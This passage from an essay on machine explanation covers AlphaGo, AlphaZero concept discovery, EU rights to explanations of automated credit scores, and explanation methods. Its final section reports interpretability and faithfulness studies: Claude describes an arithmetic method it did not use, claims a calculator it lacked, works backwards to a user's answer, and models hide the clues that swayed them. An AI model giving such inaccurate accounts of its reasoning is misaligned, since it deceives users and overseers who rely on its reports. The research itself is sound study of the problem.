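MYCIN's rules came from specialists who could explain at least some of them. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go, learned much of its skill by playing against itself and couldn't explain any of it. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. If a machine must be able to give reasons to count as intelligent, AlphaGo wasn't intelligent even at Go.

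### Move 37

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", which puts a stone diagonally next to an opposing one. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect the memories of two people from DeepMind in *AI Finds A Way*. David Silver, who was with the team in Seoul, says that Go players were so shocked by one of AlphaGo's moves that they wondered whether the person placing its stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the others. Baker stopped talking for a moment, then tried to work out why the program had chosen the move. The people in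 the room, some of whom had helped to build AlphaGo, spent the next hour or two discussing what its plan might be.

Fan Hui, a European champion who had advised the team, was also puzzled at first. After about ten seconds he saw how the stone fit with the 18 black stones already on the board. So the move had a justifying reason, but it was supplied by Fan Hui rather than AlphaGo.

AlphaGo could supply only numbers and sequences of moves. Google reported that, according to its data, the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. The figure therefore measures how unusual a move is, not how good it is. The program also estimated its chance of winning and predicted a continuation, but Baker could not have learned from either what the stone was for.

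### How the program chooses

AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves in a given position, each with a probability called its prior, and to estimate which side would win. A search then tried continuations and kept a running average of the estimates it reached after each move. This average is the move's value, which ranges from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The search can't examine everything, so it needs a rule for deciding what to look at next. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without any human games, gave each move the score

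value + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move),

and explored the move with the highest score. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has neglected.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. One move has a value of 0.50, a prior of 0.40 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.40 × 10/61, or 0.57. Another has a value of 0.52, a prior of 0.05 and 5 visits, so it scores 0.52 + 0.05 × 10/6, or 0.60, and the search tries it next. If its value stayed at 0.52, it would get five visits in a row before the first move overtook it. But if the next visit produced an estimate of 0.22, its value would drop to 0.47 and the search would return to the first move after that one visit.

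When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. If the search had stopped after those 100 visits, the program would have played the first move despite its slightly lower value, because an average of 60 estimates is more reliable than an average of five.

Move 37 had a prior of about 0.0001. With c at 1, that adds 0.001 to the score of an untried move after 100 visits, and 0.1 after a million. The low prior therefore counted heavily against the move, and AlphaGo played it because the search kept getting good results from it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts search's contribution to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating at around 2,000 points. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 100,000.

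### Whether a line of play is a reason

If someone asks a chess player why she didn't take a pawn, she may answer, "Because then his rook comes down and it's mate." This is a good reason, and it is just a line of play, which a chess program can also print. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) excludes forced checkmates from its tests because the program's own mating line already explains the move.

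A printed line can also be a more faithful explanation than most people could give. The shoppers who praised their stockings were wrong about what had influenced them, whereas the search did examine the line, and the result affected its choice. But it is only one of the thousands of lines that contributed to the averages, too many for anyone to read.

Most lines the program searches stop before checkmate, at a position that the network rates at, say, 0.52. A player who asks what is good about that position can let the program search further, but she will get a longer line with another number at the end. MYCIN likewise couldn't explain its rule against giving tetracycline to young children. A specialist could have told a student that the drug can discolour developing teeth, whereas nobody had put the reasons behind AlphaGo's ratings into words.

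Technology and Society's *Why Did the AI Cross The Road* (2018) contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It calls Deep Blue's rationale "fairly straightforward" because the machine looked ahead by brute force. AlphaGo also looked ahead, and the more important difference is how the two programs judged the positions they reached. People chose the features that Deep Blue counted, so they could list them, while AlphaGo's networks learned their own.

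A line of play also justifies a move in one position only. It is still a reason, but it usually leaves out the general point that a student would most like to hear. An example is that the opponent's king will be short of squares, a reason the player can use again in other games.

Since the search proceeds by explicit steps, a ban on deduction would presumably forbid it and leave the network to choose moves without it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a chess network that still reaches 2750 Elo, a rating few grandmasters achieve, without any search. On Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, the same network falls close to amateur level. That doesn't prove that a search would have improved its play, but it is a reason to doubt that removing explicit reasoning would make a machine more predictable.

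### Michie's demand that machines teach

Donald Michie, one of the founders of British AI research, proposed in 1988 that machine learning should be judged on more than accuracy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three levels. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as a logical rule. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone.

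AlphaGo Zero outplays experts, but it is a weak learner by this standard because its knowledge consists of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) says that machine learning came to favour such methods partly because accuracy is easier to measure than comprehensibility.

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues proposed a way to measure how comprehensible a rule is to a group of people. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reports that their measure is the average accuracy with which members of the group can apply the rule to new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. If they sort 17 out of 20 new cases correctly on average, the rule scores 0.85 for that group.

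Their experiment used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical definitions from examples. One such definition might be "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z." The participants couldn't reliably work out the tested concept from the examples, but they could apply it to new cases once they had the program's definition. The one-page instruction sheet on chick sexing improved novices in much the same way, but the researchers had to write it because the sexers hadn't written one.

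Michie's highest level is a better test than whether an explanation sounds good, because it checks what people can do afterwards. Fluent explanations can still fail to teach. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations generated by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning. But the result depends as much on the learners as on the machine. A program whose proof helps mathematicians but baffles ten-year-olds would pass with one group and fail with the other. Teaching is also a poor requirement for intelligence, because a brilliant physicist can be a hopeless lecturer.

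People can also learn from a program that plays moves without explaining them. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings, or joseki, that people had developed over thousands of years. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's method to learn chess and shogi as well as Go. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without any human games.

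In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people didn't already have. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they took the line that the search rated best and some worse lines, and recorded the network's internal activity at every step. They then looked for a short list of weights that, applied to this activity, gave the best line a higher total than the worse ones at every step. They called each list a concept.

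Suppose, as a simplified example, that the network's activity consisted of only two numbers. Along the preferred line they are (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and along a worse line they are (1, 2) and then (2, 5). The weights (1, 0) select the first number, which is higher along the preferred line at both steps (3 against 1, then 4 against 2). That number may reflect whatever makes the line good. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers instead of two.

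To find which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, then tested whether it chose better moves in new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games than from its activity in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both stages.

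Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
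| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes with that average and that mix of gains and losses would produce a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

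In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would have lost.

Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers made that comparison with the weaker program, which learned less from random positions, but another four world champions would have been hard to recruit.

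The grandmasters never saw any concept stated in words, because the method doesn't produce such statements. The researchers describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. So AlphaZero's lines seem to have taught people something that neither the program nor the researchers could put clearly into words. Michie's levels don't allow for this, because an ultra-strong learner must also be a strong one.

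### Explanations written by another program

Press and Golubev asked eight language models to explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, preferred one move to another in 100 positions from games between masters. They showed the models four positions that followed from the better move and four that followed from the worse one. The models had to name a feature present in the first group and absent from the second, and write it as a small piece of code so that a computer could check for it in other positions.

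The models often picked features that fitted the examples but had nothing to do with why the move was good, such as Black having a pawn on d6. Press and Golubev tested each feature on 24 new positions. Eight followed from the better move, eight followed from the worse one, and eight began with the better move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. Each feature's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups, and the models averaged between 3 and 17 per cent.

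Press and Golubev then had each model collect features in advance, and kept those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, was true of 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. When the models drew their explanations from these features, the averages rose to between 17 and 30 per cent. This was a clear improvement, but still below the average of about 35 per cent that tossing a coin for each position would give. Even the better explanations usually failed on at least one group.

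Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and chose the new kind in 60 per cent of 232 responses, though the margin of error includes 50 per cent. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. Experts evidently differ about what makes a good explanation of a chess move, so it is harder to say what a machine would have to provide.

Press and Golubev look for reasons that justify a move, and say they aren't testing whether an explanation reproduces the program's internal reasoning. In 2018, Technology and Society discussed joining AlphaZero to a program that answers questions, and warned that if engineers built the rationale to suit the question, they might have taught the machine to lie. "Lie" is too strong a word for a sincere attempt to say what is good about a move, but it would be fair if the system presented that attempt as a record of how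 it chose the move.

### Whether the reasons belong to the machine

People can extract knowledge from a thing that doesn't have that knowledge itself. Scientists can learn about medieval droughts from the rings of an old tree, but the tree doesn't know any history. If AlphaZero were only a source of chess ideas for researchers, it would deserve no more credit for knowledge than the tree does.

The difference is that AlphaZero uses what it has learned. If someone put Black's pawn back on its original square and ran the search again, a program that plays as well as AlphaZero should no longer sacrifice the queen. Its choice depends on the pawn's position, which is what makes the sacrifice good. The program therefore responds to a reason that it can't state, as a good chicken sexer responds to the shape of a bump.

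This doesn't amount to giving reasons. Schut and colleagues chose which lines to compare, discarded more than 98 per cent of what they found and wrote the descriptions, and the grandmasters worked out for themselves what the puzzles had in common. Schut and colleagues also use "concept" in a much weaker sense than Brandom does. Theirs is a list of weights, which can help to pick a move even if nobody, including the machine, can say what follows from it or what it rules out. So the ability to explain AlphaZero's skill belongs mostly to the people who studied it.

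If engineers built Press and Golubev's method into Stockfish so that it could answer a player who asked "why?", the combined system would give reasons in a modest way. But Stockfish would still play the same moves, just as MYCIN would have prescribed the same drugs without its explanation routines.

A defender of the criterion might instead say that AlphaGo was never intelligent, only very good at Go. Block's objection to the table of ready-made answers doesn't support this, because AlphaGo's programmers didn't think of move 37 and couldn't explain it when they saw it. Brandom's argument supports a narrower claim, that AlphaGo had no concepts in his sense and so didn't understand Go as Fan Hui did. For intelligence in general, Descartes's second test is more useful than the demand for reasons, because it tests range of ability, and AlphaGo, which could beat Lee Sedol at Go, couldn't have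 played him at draughts.

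## A refused phone contract and the explanations owed for automated scores

People in the European Union have a right to an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects them. The Union's highest court set out what that right includes in a case about a refused €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer it calls CK. A phone operator in Austria had refused to sign or extend her contract because an automated assessment rated her not creditworthy enough. The rating came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments.

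CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The company went to court, arguing that it could withhold anything further as a trade secret. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had supplied nothing further. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

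The information she had received was also suspicious. It included a score showing very good credit, yet the operator had refused her for bad credit, so she seemed to have been given an explanation of a score that nobody had used.

### What the company had to explain

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be faithful, so a good reason for refusing CK would not suffice if it had played no part in her score. If the real profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had reported, the company had to explain the difference too.

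The explanation must also be short and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so a complete printout of the rules MYCIN used in a consultation could be perfectly faithful and still not meet the requirement. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to see scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her. The Court of Justice suggested the simpler option of telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That would be more useful to most people than a formula, but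 harder to check.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

According to the Court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights to express their point of view and to contest the decision. CK could hardly contest the use of her address if she didn't know it had been used. These rights apply to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies on it heavily.

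*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the Court interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the ruling didn't get CK a phone contract.

### Article 86 and its starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. A person can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

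Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a bank employee who refuses a loan after looking at a score. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it would probably have added little for CK.

The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the article and its date unchanged. But the regulation postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that these include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

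As written, then, Article 86 already applies. A company could answer that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. Another amended provision favours the company. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act covers its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) People refused credit therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not even then if the scoring system is an older one whose design hasn't changed significantly.

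### Dividing a score between income and address

A company can't look up an opaque model's reasons the way MYCIN could look up its own, so engineers have developed ways to calculate an explanation from outside the model. One of them uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among the players of a game. In machine learning, the pieces of data take the place of the players.

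Suppose a model scores phone customers on their income and address. An applicant called Eva scores 50, the average, before the model has any data about her. She would score 60 with her income alone and 40 with her address alone, and she scores 45 with both. Engineers usually calculate scores for incomplete data by filling the gaps with other applicants' data.

The contribution of Eva's income depends on when they add it. If they add it first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, a gain of 10. If they add it after the address, it raises the score from 40 to 45, a gain of only 5. The address takes away 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

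income: (10 + 5) / 2 = +7.5

address: (−10 − 15) / 2 = −12.5

They add up to −5, exactly the difference between the average score and Eva's. The calculation grows quickly as pieces of data are added. Thirty pieces can be combined in over a billion ways, so software usually relies on samples or shortcuts.

Eva can see from the two numbers that her address hurt her more than her income helped, but not that the combination mattered. Her income alone adds 10 points and her address alone removes 10, so she would have scored 50 if the two didn't interact. The model subtracts another 5 when it has both, and the Shapley calculation assigns half of that to each. Perhaps the model treats well-paid people in her district as suspect, and she might want to challenge that.

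The numbers also depend on whom Eva is compared with. If the engineers filled the gaps with data from her own neighbours, her address would seem to matter much less. Neither number shows what score she needed.

### The smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to a person's data that would have altered the decision. The Court of Justice suggested something close to this for CK. Suppose the operator accepts anyone who scores at least 50, Eva earns €1,800 a month, and each extra €100 would add one point to her score. The operator could then tell her, "You were refused because your income was €1,800 a month. If it had been €2,300, you would have been accepted."

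Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A computer searches for an alternative set of data, x′, that makes the following as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the score for the alternative data, y′ is the score the person needed, and d measures how far the alternative is from her real data, x. The search increases the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. At €2,300 Eva's score is exactly 50, so the first part is zero and only the distance remains.

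That distance is hard to measure. Eva would also have been accepted with an average address, because her income alone gives her 60, but it is unclear whether moving to another district is a smaller change than earning €500 more. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that kind of data normally varies. This works well for incomes, but less clearly for addresses.

The company could therefore give Eva the explanation about income, which is true, and never mention her address. She might spend a year trying to earn more without learning that her address had also lowered her score. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the method when a company has something to hide. The Court's ruling gives some protection, since it requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used. A company could also give several counterfactuals, including at least one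 for each piece of data that made a large difference.

Neither method shows whether Eva's address is a good reason to refuse her. Even if people in her district miss more payments on average, she may always have paid her bills.

### Whether to use opaque models at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should avoid this problem by using models that people can read. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that a simpler model used to explain an opaque one must sometimes give different results, because if the results always matched, the simpler model could replace the opaque one.

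Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can use more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin describes a model with only three rules that predicts about as well on data from Florida. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else.

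A defendant could find an error in these rules in a minute. He could also see that the first rule treats him differently from a woman of the same age, and object. A readable model can still be unfair, but the unfairness is much harder to hide.

Rudin's argument about disagreement doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which is a claim about a single case that engineers can check by running the model again. Her point about accuracy is more important for CK. Rudin denies that opaque models are generally more accurate on data that already consists of meaningful items, such as income or the number of missed payments. If she is right about credit scores, a company gains little by using an opaque model and then explaining it. X-rays are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing, though Rudin's group has built image models that justify a result by showing similar parts of earlier images.

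The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque medical models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that didn't work. London concludes that when medical knowledge is this incomplete, careful evidence that a system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

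A study of pneumonia patients makes his position harder to defend. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues, describes an earlier project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk, which was true in the records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home on the basis of that prediction could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the system's rules. The project also had a more accurate neural network, but they worried that it had learned the same pattern and decided not to use it on patients.

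London can reply that accuracy on old records is not the kind of evidence he means, and that a proper trial would have exposed the mistake. That is true, but it is much better to find such a mistake by reading the rule before patients die from it. His argument is strongest when a test closely resembles the way doctors will use the system and a mistake does little harm.

His argument also applies less well to phone companies than to hospitals. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, but CK and the operator disagreed about what should happen to her, and the operator's accuracy alone gave her no reason to accept its decision. So someone can consistently accept an unexplained X-ray program and still demand an explanation of a credit score.

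### Short explanations and double standards

Tim Miller's research survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, supports the Court's preference for brevity. Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two causes selected from many. Eva is asking why the operator refused her instead of accepting her. She could learn this from a one-sentence counterfactual, but not from a list of thirty Shapley values.

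But somebody has to choose which causes to mention. A friend would choose the ones Eva needs to know about, whereas a company may choose the least embarrassing ones. Research on which explanations people find satisfying can't show that those explanations are adequate for a complaint.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, whose decisions are also opaque. We accept reasons in ordinary terms from a judge, such as the seriousness of the offence, and Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should usually be enough from machines. The experiment in which people defended their choice of a face they hadn't chosen gives this view some support by showing how little a person's sincere explanation may reveal about the causes of a decision.

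This is a good objection to anyone who wants a complete account of a neural network's workings. It has less force against the Court, which rejected such accounts as unhelpful. But the Court does require an explanation of the principles actually applied, and a human loan officer may not know what influenced her. I think a stricter standard for machines is justified here, because engineers can change Eva's address and run the same model again, while nobody can erase a loan officer's memory and repeat the interview. A single model may also score millions of people, so a bad rule does more damage than one officer's prejudice.

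### Whether explanations improve decisions

If explanations helped people notice when a machine was wrong, that would be another reason to require them. The evidence that they do is mixed, and most of it concerns professionals who use a system, not the people it scores.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. Predictions from an ordinary model improved this by 2.9 percentage points, and by 4.4 when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. The researchers then used deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could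 be due to chance. When the highlighted areas were irrelevant to the disease, the clinicians mostly failed to treat this as a warning.

Better explanations may help more. Chanda and colleagues reported in 2024 that dermatologists were more confident but no more accurate when an AI system described the suspicious features of skin lesions than when it gave the same advice without explanations. In a 2025 study with 76 dermatologists, they found that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with an ordinary AI system. The doctors examined only 16 images, so the study is weak evidence that a clinic would see the same gain.

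*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

These results are evidence against requiring explanations as a way to make experts more accurate. They have little bearing on CK, who didn't need help with a diagnosis. To test whether explanations help people in CK's position, researchers could give refused applicants different explanations, plant errors in some of their files, and count how many errors each group found and got corrected. An explanation could help applicants correct errors even if it didn't help doctors make diagnoses.

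### Unfit to decide is not the same as unintelligent

Even if Dun & Bradstreet's score was correct and CK would have missed her payments, she had a right to the explanation, because she couldn't know that the score was correct without a chance to examine it. Fairness also requires more than accuracy. If a company refuses Eva because of what her neighbours do, she can reasonably object that the reason is not about her, even if the prediction is sound.

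Neither reason depends on how intelligent the system is. The Court did not ask whether Dun & Bradstreet's system understood credit or anything else, and the duty to explain would be the same for a ten-line program that added up points as for a machine more intelligent than any banker. Boone's coding program may likewise have been unfit for its job without being unintelligent.

The law also places the duty on the company. An employee could run the model with a different address, write to Eva about the result and deal with her complaint. A clear, accurate letter would give Eva what she needed, even though the model had explained nothing.

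## Language models asked how they reached an answer

A credit model can't explain why it scored Eva at 45, but a large language model will explain any answer it gives, immediately and in good English. The language model therefore seems to meet the reason-giving criterion easily. How useful its explanations are depends on whether someone wants a justification for the answer or a true account of what caused it, and researchers have found ways to check both.

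### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they followed the calculation inside the model. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and traced how some features activated others.

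The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the total, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits. The 6 and the 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5, a link the model had memorised. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two paths gave the right answer.

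When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This method, which schools teach, justifies the answer, but it isn't how the model found it. The researchers traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and saw the same features active as before.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add "in its head" without that guidance. The two skills developed separately, and nothing in the training made them agree.

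The researchers also tested whether the last-digit feature affects the output. The same feature was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 had to end in 5, and the model wrote 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18.

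Other language models add in ways even less like the school method. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes work at MIT on models that represent numbers as positions on a helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a model that adds 6 and 8 by calculating several remainders at once. The two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 3 when divided by 5, so their sum must leave 4. They leave 6 and 8 when divided by 10, and these add up to 14, so the sum must also leave 4. Remainders for larger divisors can then distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. If such a model's explanation is that it carried the 1, the explanation is almost certainly wrong.

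Claude did worse than most adults would, since they could correctly report how they had done a sum like 36 + 59, at least down to the single digits. But the steps it writes are sometimes accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found that it was. They also gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one. In another, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8, although the true value, in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its steps to reach the new one.

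These few examples come from one old model, and the researchers chose them because their method worked on them. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of what the model does and takes several hours of human work.

### Clues that change the answer

Researchers can also test explanations without looking inside the model. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models practice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions but didn't mention the pattern when they explained their choices, much as the shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings.

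Suppose a model correctly answers that the atmosphere of Mars is mostly carbon dioxide. The researchers ask again, adding the clue that a professor thinks the answer is nitrogen, and the model switches to nitrogen. They then read its chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. They count it as faithful in this respect if the model acknowledges the professor's influence there, and as unfaithful if the model argues only that nitrogen is common in planetary atmospheres. Unlike the stockings study, this method shows which individual answers the clue changed.

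In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of clue to test "reasoning models", which developers train to write a long chain of thought. When a clue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the clue were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

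*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of clue. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a clue and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 answers. Clues changed 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the clues ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

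The rate also depended on the type of clue. The models acknowledged a clue 53.9 per cent of the time when it was the opinion of the user or an expert, but only 35.5 per cent of the time when it appealed to consistency, such as a supposed earlier answer of their own. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful clues but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps a model given a helpful clue can easily find an independent argument for the answer, and so does not need to mention the clue.

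These results don't show that models became two or three times as honest between 2025 and 2026, because the studies tested mostly different models and Young didn't test the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. It is also hard to decide what counts as acknowledging a clue. Another of Young's studies scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

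The difference between acknowledging 25 and 90 per cent of clues matters a great deal to someone reading an explanation. Suppose clues determine 20 answers in 100, and the model never cites a clue that had no effect. If it acknowledges 25 per cent of the clues that did, it mentions 5 and omits 15. When an explanation mentions no clue, the chance that one determined the answer is then 15 in 95, or about 16 per cent, only slightly below the original 20 per cent. If the model acknowledges 90 per cent, it omits 2, and the chance falls to 2 in 82, or about 2.4 per cent.

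Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the clue in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He takes this to suggest that the models recognise the clue's influence and then suppress it. That is possible, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of what came before. One could test this simply by asking each model, after its answer, whether the professor's opinion had made a difference.

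In the Mars example, the model's explanation also leaves out the better of its two reasons. A professor's opinion is some evidence about Mars, whereas the argument about other planets is weak. "I changed my answer because a professor disagreed" would have been a more faithful explanation and a better justification.

### Reasoning before a verdict and justification after it

A chain of thought can be wrong about what produced an answer and still contain a good argument. Henselmans and colleagues tested how well models could defend the arguments they gave before and after their verdicts on moral dilemmas. For each argument, a judge model chose suitable critical questions. For example, someone who argues from an action's consequences should be able to say how likely they are. The model being tested answered the questions, and two judge models scored its defence on whether its claims were acceptable,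 relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

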